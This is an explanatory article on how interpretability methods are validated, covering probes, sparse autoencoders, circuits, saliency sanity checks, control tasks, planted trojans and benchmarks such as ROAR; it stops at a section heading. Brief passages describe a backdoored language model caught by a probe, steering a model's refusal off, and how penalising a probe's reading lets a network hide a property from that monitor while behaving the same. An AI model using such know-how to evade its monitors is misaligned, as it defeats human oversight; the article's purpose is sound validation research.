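# Validating interpretability methods, and whether they stay valid when used to change a model

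## What does an interpretability method claim, and when is the claim valid?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what a trained neural network computes internally and why it gives a particular output. Developers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training finds the numbers that make it perform well, and those numbers come with no explanation. Interpretability methods try to supply one. Because an explanation can look reasonable and still be wrong, researchers need ways to test these methods, especially when someone plans to change the network based on what a method found.

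A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using stored values called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and position while processing an input, so activations vary with the input while the weights stay fixed. In a language model, a position corresponds to a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a trained model's weights again, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

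Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, so the total after a layer is the total before it plus the attention and MLP outputs (leaving out a normalisation step). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that this additive form lets researchers split the computation into contributions from individual components.

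*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to study a network. Researchers can take it apart and ask what each part does, or they can pick a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. The first approach involves decomposing the network, describing the parts and then validating the descriptions. A description is a hypothesis until researchers validate it, and if it fails, they have to change either the description or the decomposition.

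### Four families of method

An attribution method gives each input feature or internal component a score for how much it contributed to an output. For an image classifier, the simplest version computes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output, and draws the result as a heat map over the image. The map shows which pixels the prediction is sensitive to, but not how the network represents those pixels or what the layers do with them. Different attribution methods can also produce substantially different maps for the same prediction, as Barez and colleagues note.

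A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A researcher might collect the activations at one layer for a few thousand sentences labelled positive or negative, then fit a function ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe predicts well on new sentences, the property is readable from that layer. Researchers generally prefer linear probes, because a more powerful classifier might compute the property itself from other information in the activations, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network.

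A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret individually. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to address this. An SAE is a second network that approximates an activation a as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where â is the reconstruction and f lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. A person or a language model then examines the inputs that activate a feature and gives it a name, such as "legal language". The training objective does not take meaning into account, so the name is a guess that has to be tested separately.

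A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer transformer, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains the information that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to C and makes C more likely as the next token. Researchers find and test circuits mostly through ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or another fixed value, and activation patching, which replaces it with its value on a different input.

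### Five claims that sound alike

Suppose a researcher studies how a chat model refuses harmful requests, and suppose layer 15 looks interesting. She might claim any of the following.

1. Presence: a probe can read from the activations at layer 15 whether the model will refuse.
2. Use: later layers depend on that information when they produce the refusal.
3. Location: the components responsible for refusal sit at layer 15 and not somewhere else.
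4. Control: adding a certain vector at layer 15 makes the model refuse, and subtracting it makes the model comply, as predicted.
5. Completeness: the account covers everything that decides whether the model refuses.

In research papers, "the model represents refusal at layer 15" can mean any of these. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using the causal ladder of computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung covers associations (whether A and B occur together), the middle rung covers interventions (whether changing A changes B), and the top rung covers counterfactuals (whether changing A would have changed B for this very input). Evidence from one rung is not enough to justify a claim on the next. In their refusal example, a probe shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer. An experiment that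 overwrites the activations and produces more refusals shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal).

Decoding information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it, because the information can be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later layers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends reporting decodability and use separately and basing causal claims only on evidence of use. Decodability is still enough for someone who only wants an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 on a model with a hidden backdoor, which behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. A simple linear probe detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, where AUROC is the chance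 that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Conversely, an ablation that changes nothing doesn't show that the network makes no use of the component's information, because a redundant pathway may cover the loss.

Researchers often find one set of components that affects a behaviour and then describe it as the only one. If patching a set of components changes the behaviour, that set is sufficient to shift the output. Joshi and colleagues stress that other sets may do equally well, and that a set can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it.

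A component can pass the usual tests of importance, readability and repair and still not do what its label predicts when a researcher moves its activations into another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time arithmetic by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. A classifier could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggest a head that carries the instruction "add". Quirke then moved the head activations from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt, and the score of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But activations from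 a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.338, so the activations had carried over general context and not the instruction to add. The complete version of this test covered roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and many of the effects are reported without full confidence intervals, so the result doesn't rule out an instruction elsewhere in these models that can be moved between prompts.

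Completeness is the rarest of the five. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour under study. The remainder may include exactly the edge cases that matter for a safety argument.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the rung each method supports with the rung the claim's wording implies. They found that readers could take roughly half the claims as stronger than their evidence. This figure counts loose wording, not false results. The annotators mapped verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto the ladder, but many researchers use those verbs out of habit without meaning anything causal.

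### What a valid claim has to satisfy

Faithfulness is the oldest criterion in regular use. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

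This distinction rules out several natural tests of faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would already have to understand the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons written by human annotators doesn't work either, because annotators record what the model should have relied on. Improvement in users' decisions is also weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the more sensible-looking maps and do better at their task, even though no map reflected the model's computation.

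The same paper argues that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs, than whether it is faithful at all. An explanation approximates a complicated process and so loses information, which means a critic can always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the process. Six years later, there is still no direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, because researchers have to assess it through proxies and the results can vary across tasks and models.

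*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) borrows three further standards from the philosophy and practice of science. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method identifies the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances. It has predictive power if we can use it to predict how the model will behave under specified conditions, including ones nobody has tried.

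They illustrate the standards with a machine translation model that turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, using a masculine article for "doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that drives this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be a "doctor" neuron, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or a "male" neuron, in which case it may be doing nothing objectionable. Repeating the analysis would not distinguish these readings, but testing the neuron on unfamiliar input could. If the input describes a man who is not a doctor, a "male" neuron should be active and a "doctor" neuron should not.

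Lee and colleagues apply the standards to four method families and reach the verdicts below. Unlike the list above, theirs leaves out circuits and includes concept bottleneck models and attention. Concept bottleneck models force a network to reach its output through concepts that experts have named beforehand. Attention here means heat maps of how strongly a transformer's heads connect one position to another.

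| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

No family meets all three. These are judgements from a position paper, not experimental scores, and some are better supported than others. The "no" for sparse autoencoders has concrete evidence. Their features depend on the data used to train the autoencoder, and a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text failed to carry over to web text. The "yes" for probes is less reassuring than it seems, because a probe can give consistent results by testing whether a property is present, which is the easiest of the questions.

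Specificity measures how far an intervention affects the target behaviour while leaving others alone. Barez and colleagues define it as |s(S, B)| / Σ |s(S, B′)|, where s(S, B) is the average effect on behaviour B of intervening on components S, and the sum runs over the target and a chosen set of control behaviours. If an ablation lowers refusal by 6 points and lowers arithmetic and translation by 1 point each, its specificity for refusal is 6/8, or 0.75. The score depends heavily on which control behaviours the researcher includes, so a high score against two controls that the intervention was unlikely to affect is weak evidence that it leaves other behaviours alone.

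A method is competitive if no simpler method would have done as well. Barez and colleagues criticize many papers for skipping this comparison, and recommend random directions in activation space, single neurons, principal components and ordinary supervised probes as baselines. A method that loses to these may still describe the network correctly, but its good score is no longer evidence that it found anything special. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes judging methods by the decisions and interventions they make possible.

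### A network with two numbers

The following example network is small enough to check by hand. Each input has a single property s, equal to +1 or −1, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The network stores s in two activation coordinates, u = s and v = s, but computes its output from u alone, as output = 2u. A researcher trains a probe that reads v.

| Change to the activations | Output when s = +1 | Output when s = −1 | Probe reading v |
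|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | −2 | always right |
| v set to zero | 2 | −2 | can only guess |
| u set to zero | 0 | 0 | always right |

The probe is perfectly accurate on the unmodified network, and it would be on fresh inputs and with another random seed. However, setting v to zero leaves the output unchanged, while setting u to zero removes the output but leaves the probe correct. The network therefore uses the property only in u, although it is present in both u and v. Because u and v agree on every input, more data would not show which one the network uses, so an intervention is needed.

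The other claims also depend on whether they describe what the network stores or what its output depends on. "The property is located in v" is true if it means that the network stores a copy there, but false if it means that the output depends on v. Flipping u from +1 to −1 changes the output from 2 to −2, as an explanation based on u predicts, while flipping v has no effect. "Output = 2u" therefore fully explains the last step, whereas "the network stores s in v" is true but doesn't explain any of the output.

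### Three ways in which the model changes

An interpretability finding usually describes a fixed network. The network can be modified in three ways, and each challenges the finding's validity differently.

A developer can use a finding to edit a model by locating a fact, a bias or a behaviour and then changing the corresponding weights or activations. The edit depends on the claims about use, location and control. In the two-number network, a developer who trusts the probe and wants the output to stop depending on s will erase v and see no effect. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour.

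A developer can turn a reading into a training target by adding the method's output to the training objective, for example by penalising the model whenever a probe's output indicates an unwanted property. Training favours any change that lowers the penalty, whether or not the developer intended it. If the penalty is based on the probe that reads v, the network can lower the penalty by no longer storing s in v. The probe's accuracy then falls to chance, but the network's output is still 2u.

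A model can also change for unrelated reasons after researchers make a finding. Developers fine-tune models for new tasks, and an analysis of the old weights then describes what Barez and colleagues call a previous snapshot of the model. The change may not show in the model's behaviour. Suppose u and v are equal on every input, and fine-tuning turns output = 2u into output = u + v. The output stays the same, so no test of inputs and outputs would detect the change. But setting v to zero now halves the output, so the earlier finding that v has no effect is no longer true.

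## Does the method give the right answer where the answer is known?

We could check every claim about the two-number network by hand because we had written its weights. A researcher who gets a heat map or a list of features from a trained network has no known answer to compare it with, but she can still test the method in two ways. She can run a negative control, which means applying the method to something in which a sound method should find nothing, such as a network with random weights. She can also plant a structure in a network and see whether the method recovers it. Both checks are worth doing before anyone uses a finding to change a model. If a method gives the same output for a trained network and a random one, that output is no guide to which trained weights to edit.

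### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers ran some of the best-known controls of this kind on attribution maps for image classifiers, where people had often chosen between methods by how good the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several of these maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions and uses no model or training data. The filter's output still looked strikingly like some of the maps, and it outlined parts of the image that seemed relevant to the predicted class.

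"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first compares the maps for the same image before and after replacing trained weights with random ones. One version randomizes the layers cumulatively, starting with those nearest the output, until the whole network is random. Another randomizes one layer at a time while keeping the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. A two-input model shows why the map should change. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map.

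In the second test, they changed the data instead of the network. They shuffled the training labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorized its training set and does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map explains how images relate to labels, it should differ between the two networks.

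The maps from plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, a coarser method that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU (the function that replaces negative activations with zero), gives more appealing pictures but failed the tests. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. They changed visibly when the labels were shuffled, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and an analyst could easily have taken them for sensible explanations. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation, also failed.

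Two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results that depended on whether the signs of the pixel scores were counted. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar after averaging gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. With both, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation of absolute pixel scores reflected this, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Much of the resemblance comes from the input itself, because where a pixel is zero, as in the black background of a handwritten digit, the product is zero whatever the gradient is. The digit therefore shows through even if the gradient is pure noise.

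### The task and the similarity measure affect the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted the principle behind the tests but doubted the conclusion about guided backpropagation. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on an empty background, a map of a random network may well highlight the digit because there is nothing else in the image. A correct map of the trained network would also highlight the digit. The two maps then agree because of the task, so their agreement is not evidence against the method. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

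So they built tasks in which the right map should look different from a random network's map. In one, some of the digit images also contained a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they placed two photographs from different groups of classes side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the photograph from the first group. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but both photographs in the random one. Guided backpropagation therefore does respond to the weights, at least on tasks that require the network to ignore part of the image. However, the evidence consists of example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye.

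The similarity measure causes a separate problem. One of the measures in the original tests was SSIM, an index of structural similarity between two images, and a low SSIM between the maps before and after randomization counted as a good result. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and only C₂ remains on top, so the factor is small. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that among maps with non-negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. A method that returned random noise would thus get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may account for part of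 the good result for plain gradients.

They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper ones. If φ does not respond to the grass in a photograph, g cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map gives the grass a low score both before and after g is randomized. Skip connections also keep the map similar, because they carry activations past a randomized layer. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, the scores for the 1,000 output classes before and after randomizing a layer remained clearly correlated. In a test that blurs parts of the image and tracks the prediction, guided backpropagation beat plain gradients by a wide margin, whereas the randomization test ranks plain gradients higher.

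The argument about lower layers holds only while those layers keep their trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same even at the end of the cascade, when every layer is random. Yona and Greenfeld's point about the task is a better defence for that last step. Given these criticisms, the randomization test is useful for catching a method that ignores the weights, but it is a poor way to rank methods that depend on them.

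### Control tasks for probes

A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model already represents, for instance by learning a separate label for each word it can recognise.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for this. They studied probes on ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The probes read each word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

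| Activations and probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1, MLP probe with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear probe | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors, linear probe | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

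The large MLP probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe, but it also memorized random tags almost as well as it learned the real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it slightly lowered this probe's selectivity, to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity substantially and barely reduced accuracy. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the large MLP probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

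In the table, probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on an untrained layer, and less accurate than probes on the first layer. But random tags are harder to learn from the second layer, which suggests that word identity is less accessible there. If so, probes on that layer must get more of their accuracy from something other than recognising words. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative hypothesis to the usual view that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Under either hypothesis, selectivity is evidence only about whether a layer contains the information, not about whether the model uses it.

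Control accuracy is meant to measure the probe's own capacity, on the assumption that a representation cannot contain a random labelling. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its technique, which prompts the language model to do the task, reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Each word has a fixed random tag, and the word can usually be recovered from the activations, so control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can recover the word. Comparing the selectivity of two probes on the same layer is fairly safe, but a difference between two layers or two models may come from either the probes or the representations.

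Researchers still use control tasks, and they now tailor the random labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a written chain of reasoning will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. The probes at the layers in the paper's main analysis used information besides position, since all 50 beat the shuffled version, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

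### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared the trained models with several random versions. In one, they redrew all weights from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and redrew everything else. A third used the weights from before training. They also included a control in which each token received a fresh noise vector every time it occurred, so an SAE had nothing consistent to find.

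Each SAE's score was based on a sample of 100 of its features. A language model looked at texts in which a feature was active, wrote a description, and then used the description to judge which tokens in new examples had been correctly marked as activating the feature. In the largest model tested, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models, but people most want to use this method to interpret large ones.

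The descriptions of the random networks' features may be accurate. Words like "serendipitous" are rare, so language is sparse before it reaches any network, and a random network may largely preserve that structure. If a feature in a random network is active on a single word, describing it that way is correct, and the error would be to conclude that training created the feature. Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained from random networks, which was how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers compute more abstract properties, while in random models features were active on only one or a few tokens at every depth. The paper also cites earlier work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones, possibly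 because useful chess concepts are not rare in the way that words are.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and put the randomness in the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. One baseline fixes the decoder at random directions, and another fixes the encoder's weights at random values. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. If the usual scores measured how well an SAE had found the model's real features, normal SAEs should have won easily. They did not:

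| Measure | Normal SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random, however. When the decoder is frozen the encoder still learns, and vice versa, so a good score may come from the part that was trained. The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than 0.8 suggests. A unit vector with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature that was initially at right angles to it, while two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The comparison still shows that heavily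 restricting what the SAE can learn hardly lowers these four scores, so they should not be used as proof that an SAE has found the model's own features.

### What a pass on random weights shows

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using statistics that were common at the time, they found brain regions that appeared active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) applies the lesson to neural networks and proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. On this view, an explanation is an uncertain estimate from a sample of the network's computations, and researchers have to test it against a stated alternative, such as "a random network would give the same result".

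Suppose features from a trained network have an average interpretability score of 0.80, and features from 19 random copies have averages between 0.74 and 0.79. If training made no difference, the trained network would still rank first one time in 20, so by the usual 0.05 standard we can reject that hypothesis. But the best random copy scores only 0.01 lower, so training has raised the score a little, and most of the 0.80 has nothing to do with training. Anyone reporting such a test should give the size of the gap along with the p-value.

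Passing the randomization test shows only that a method's output depends on the network's weights, not that the output is correct. For example, a program could use the weights to seed a random number generator and draw a heat map from the random numbers. Any change to the weights would produce a completely new map, so the program would pass the test almost perfectly, even though its maps would be useless as explanations of the network.

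Failing the test is not conclusive either. If we replace the weight that produces v in the two-number network with a random nonzero number w, then v = ws. A probe trained afresh on v still reads s perfectly, because multiplying by a nonzero number loses no information. The probe fails the test even though it correctly shows that v contains s. The failure refutes only the further claim that v contains s because of training. Before running the test, a researcher should decide whether her claim is about what the network contains or about what it learned.

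### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Negative controls catch methods that find structure everywhere. To test whether a method finds real structure, researchers need a network for which the right answer is known. Yona and Greenfeld's custom tasks were a small example, since only one of the two photographs determined the label.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, an image classifier. A trojan is an implanted association between a specific trigger in the input and an unexpected output. The researchers planted them by fine-tuning the network on data that included a small share of images with false labels. Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network classify any image as a bullfrog. Four were styles, which give the whole image a texture such as elephant skin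 or wood grain. The last four were ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork. On unseen images, the patches worked 92 to 98% of the time, the styles 82 to 100% and the ordinary objects 31 to 43%.

A planted answer is only useful if the network learns the association the researchers intended. The network might have learned to react to the sharp edges of a patch pasted into a photograph instead of the smiley face on it, so Casper and colleagues blurred the edges. They designed half of the patch and style triggers to work only on one class of image, such as a green star on a wallet. They also added these triggers to images of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the network had to learn the combination of trigger and class.

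They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch. This made the test easier than real use, where someone looking for an unknown fault would not have such images. They scored each method by the correlation between its heat map and the true location of the patch, over 100 images and two networks, and used an edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient, did modestly better than it on average. Guided backpropagation was not among them, so this result agrees with the original randomization test and not with Yona and Greenfeld's examples. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, however. If a green star works only on a wallet, a faithful map could reasonably highlight both the star and the wallet, which would lower its score.

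Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature synthesis tools, two of them new. These tools construct images from scratch that push the network towards a chosen output, so the user needs no examples of the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images it had produced and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People scored well above that with the best tools, but their average didn't exceed 50% with any tool. Another group of 100 saw the images from all nine tools together and did best overall, though the margin was not statistically significant. Real debugging would be harder, because engineers don't have a list of eight options that includes the right trigger.

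### Planted features and planted circuits

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were all known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, setting the number of features and the number active at once to the correct values, which nobody knows for a real model.

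When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, came close to 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. TopK fixes the number of active features for each input, whereas BatchTopK enforces the limit only across a batch of inputs. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, all four reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well even when most of its dictionary is wrong, and it is more likely to miss rare features than common ones.

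For circuits, researchers need a network in which they know what every component does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. An operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head, an operation on a single position becomes part of an MLP, and each variable gets its own coordinates in the residual stream. For example, one program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled network first marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. An attention head then averages the marks over all positions so far, so for "a x x b" it writes 0.5 at the last position. The weights are not trained, so the compiler's user knows the circuit exactly. Casper and colleagues suggest reverse-engineering such networks as another basis for benchmarks.

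InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a set of trained transformers with known circuits. The researchers start with a program, assign each of its variables to particular components, and train the network to match the program both in normal use and when its activations are changed. Suppose the program adds three numbers by calculating a = x₁ + x₂ and then a + x₃. For the input (1, 2, 3), a is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 0), a is 9. If we patch the component assigned to a, replacing its activation on the first input with its activation on the second, the output should become 9 + 3 = 12, and training penalises the network when the output is anything else. Training also penalises the network if patching a component with no assigned role changes the output. Researchers can then compare the circuit a method reports with the one they trained into the network.

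### Is planted structure too easy, or too strange?

The main objection to all of these tests, which Casper and colleagues raise themselves, is that planted structure may differ from what ordinary training produces. Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so a trojan may be much easier to find than a real fault. If that were the only difference, good scores would be in doubt but bad scores would still be informative, because a tool that misses a strong, simple trigger is unlikely to find a weak, complicated one.

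The benchmark results suggest that a trigger's strength is not the only thing that affects whether people can find it with a tool. The ordinary objects, which were probably the most realistic triggers, worked less than half the time, while the style triggers were among the most reliable of the 12. Yet no synthesis tool was generally successful at helping people identify the styles. Several of the tools search for a patch that covers part of an image, and a style covers all of it. A score on planted triggers therefore depends partly on whether the trigger has the form the tool assumes. This makes poor scores open to doubt as well, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark should count against a tool.

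The SAE experiment shows how much the form of the planted structure can matter. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when some features were made rarer than others, with the same dictionary size and the same average number of active features. If Korznikov and colleagues had run only the version with equally common features, TopK would have looked almost perfect. Even their harder version draws the features independently, whereas in language many concepts occur together. A partial remedy is to vary the planted structure where it is least realistic, as they did. If two methods swap ranks when features become rarer or begin to occur together, their ranking on the original benchmark is a poor guide to their ranking on a trained model.

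Compiled circuits are the most artificial. A method that examines coordinates one at a time could do very well on a Tracr network, where each variable has its own coordinates, but badly on a trained model, where neurons often don't correspond to a single variable. InterpBench is closer to ordinary models because its weights are trained. But its penalty on components outside the circuit also removes backup pathways, which can hide the effect of an ablation in ordinary models, so InterpBench doesn't test how well a method handles redundancy.

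## Do the inputs and components a method names matter to the output?

A method that recovers planted structure can still be wrong about an ordinary trained model, where nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can check the method on such a model by removing the pixels or attention heads it identifies and seeing how the output changes. For a developer who plans to edit those heads, this is also an easy way to try out the edit. But removing part of a network or its input means replacing it with something else, and the result depends on the replacement.

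### Deleting pixels

In a deletion test, researchers rank an image's pixels by attribution score, overwrite the top-ranked ones with a neutral value such as the average colour, and run the classifier again. They take a larger drop in accuracy as evidence of a better ranking. However, the classifier wasn't trained on images with thousands of blanked-out pixels, so its accuracy may drop because the images differ from its training data, not because they lack information.

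Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs damaged in the same way, its accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so the original classifier failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on damaged photographs.

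Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), makes retraining part of the test. To score an attribution method, they

1. compute its map for every training and test image;
2. overwrite the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour;
3. train five new classifiers from random weights on the altered training images at each level;
4. measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

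The lower the final accuracy, the better the method's score. A random ranking and an edge detector serve as negative controls.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on three collections of photographs at every level of removal, although they had looked effective without retraining. They also did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did worse than the random ranking too. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, beat both the random ranking and the edge detector by a wide margin.

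### The retrained model is a different model

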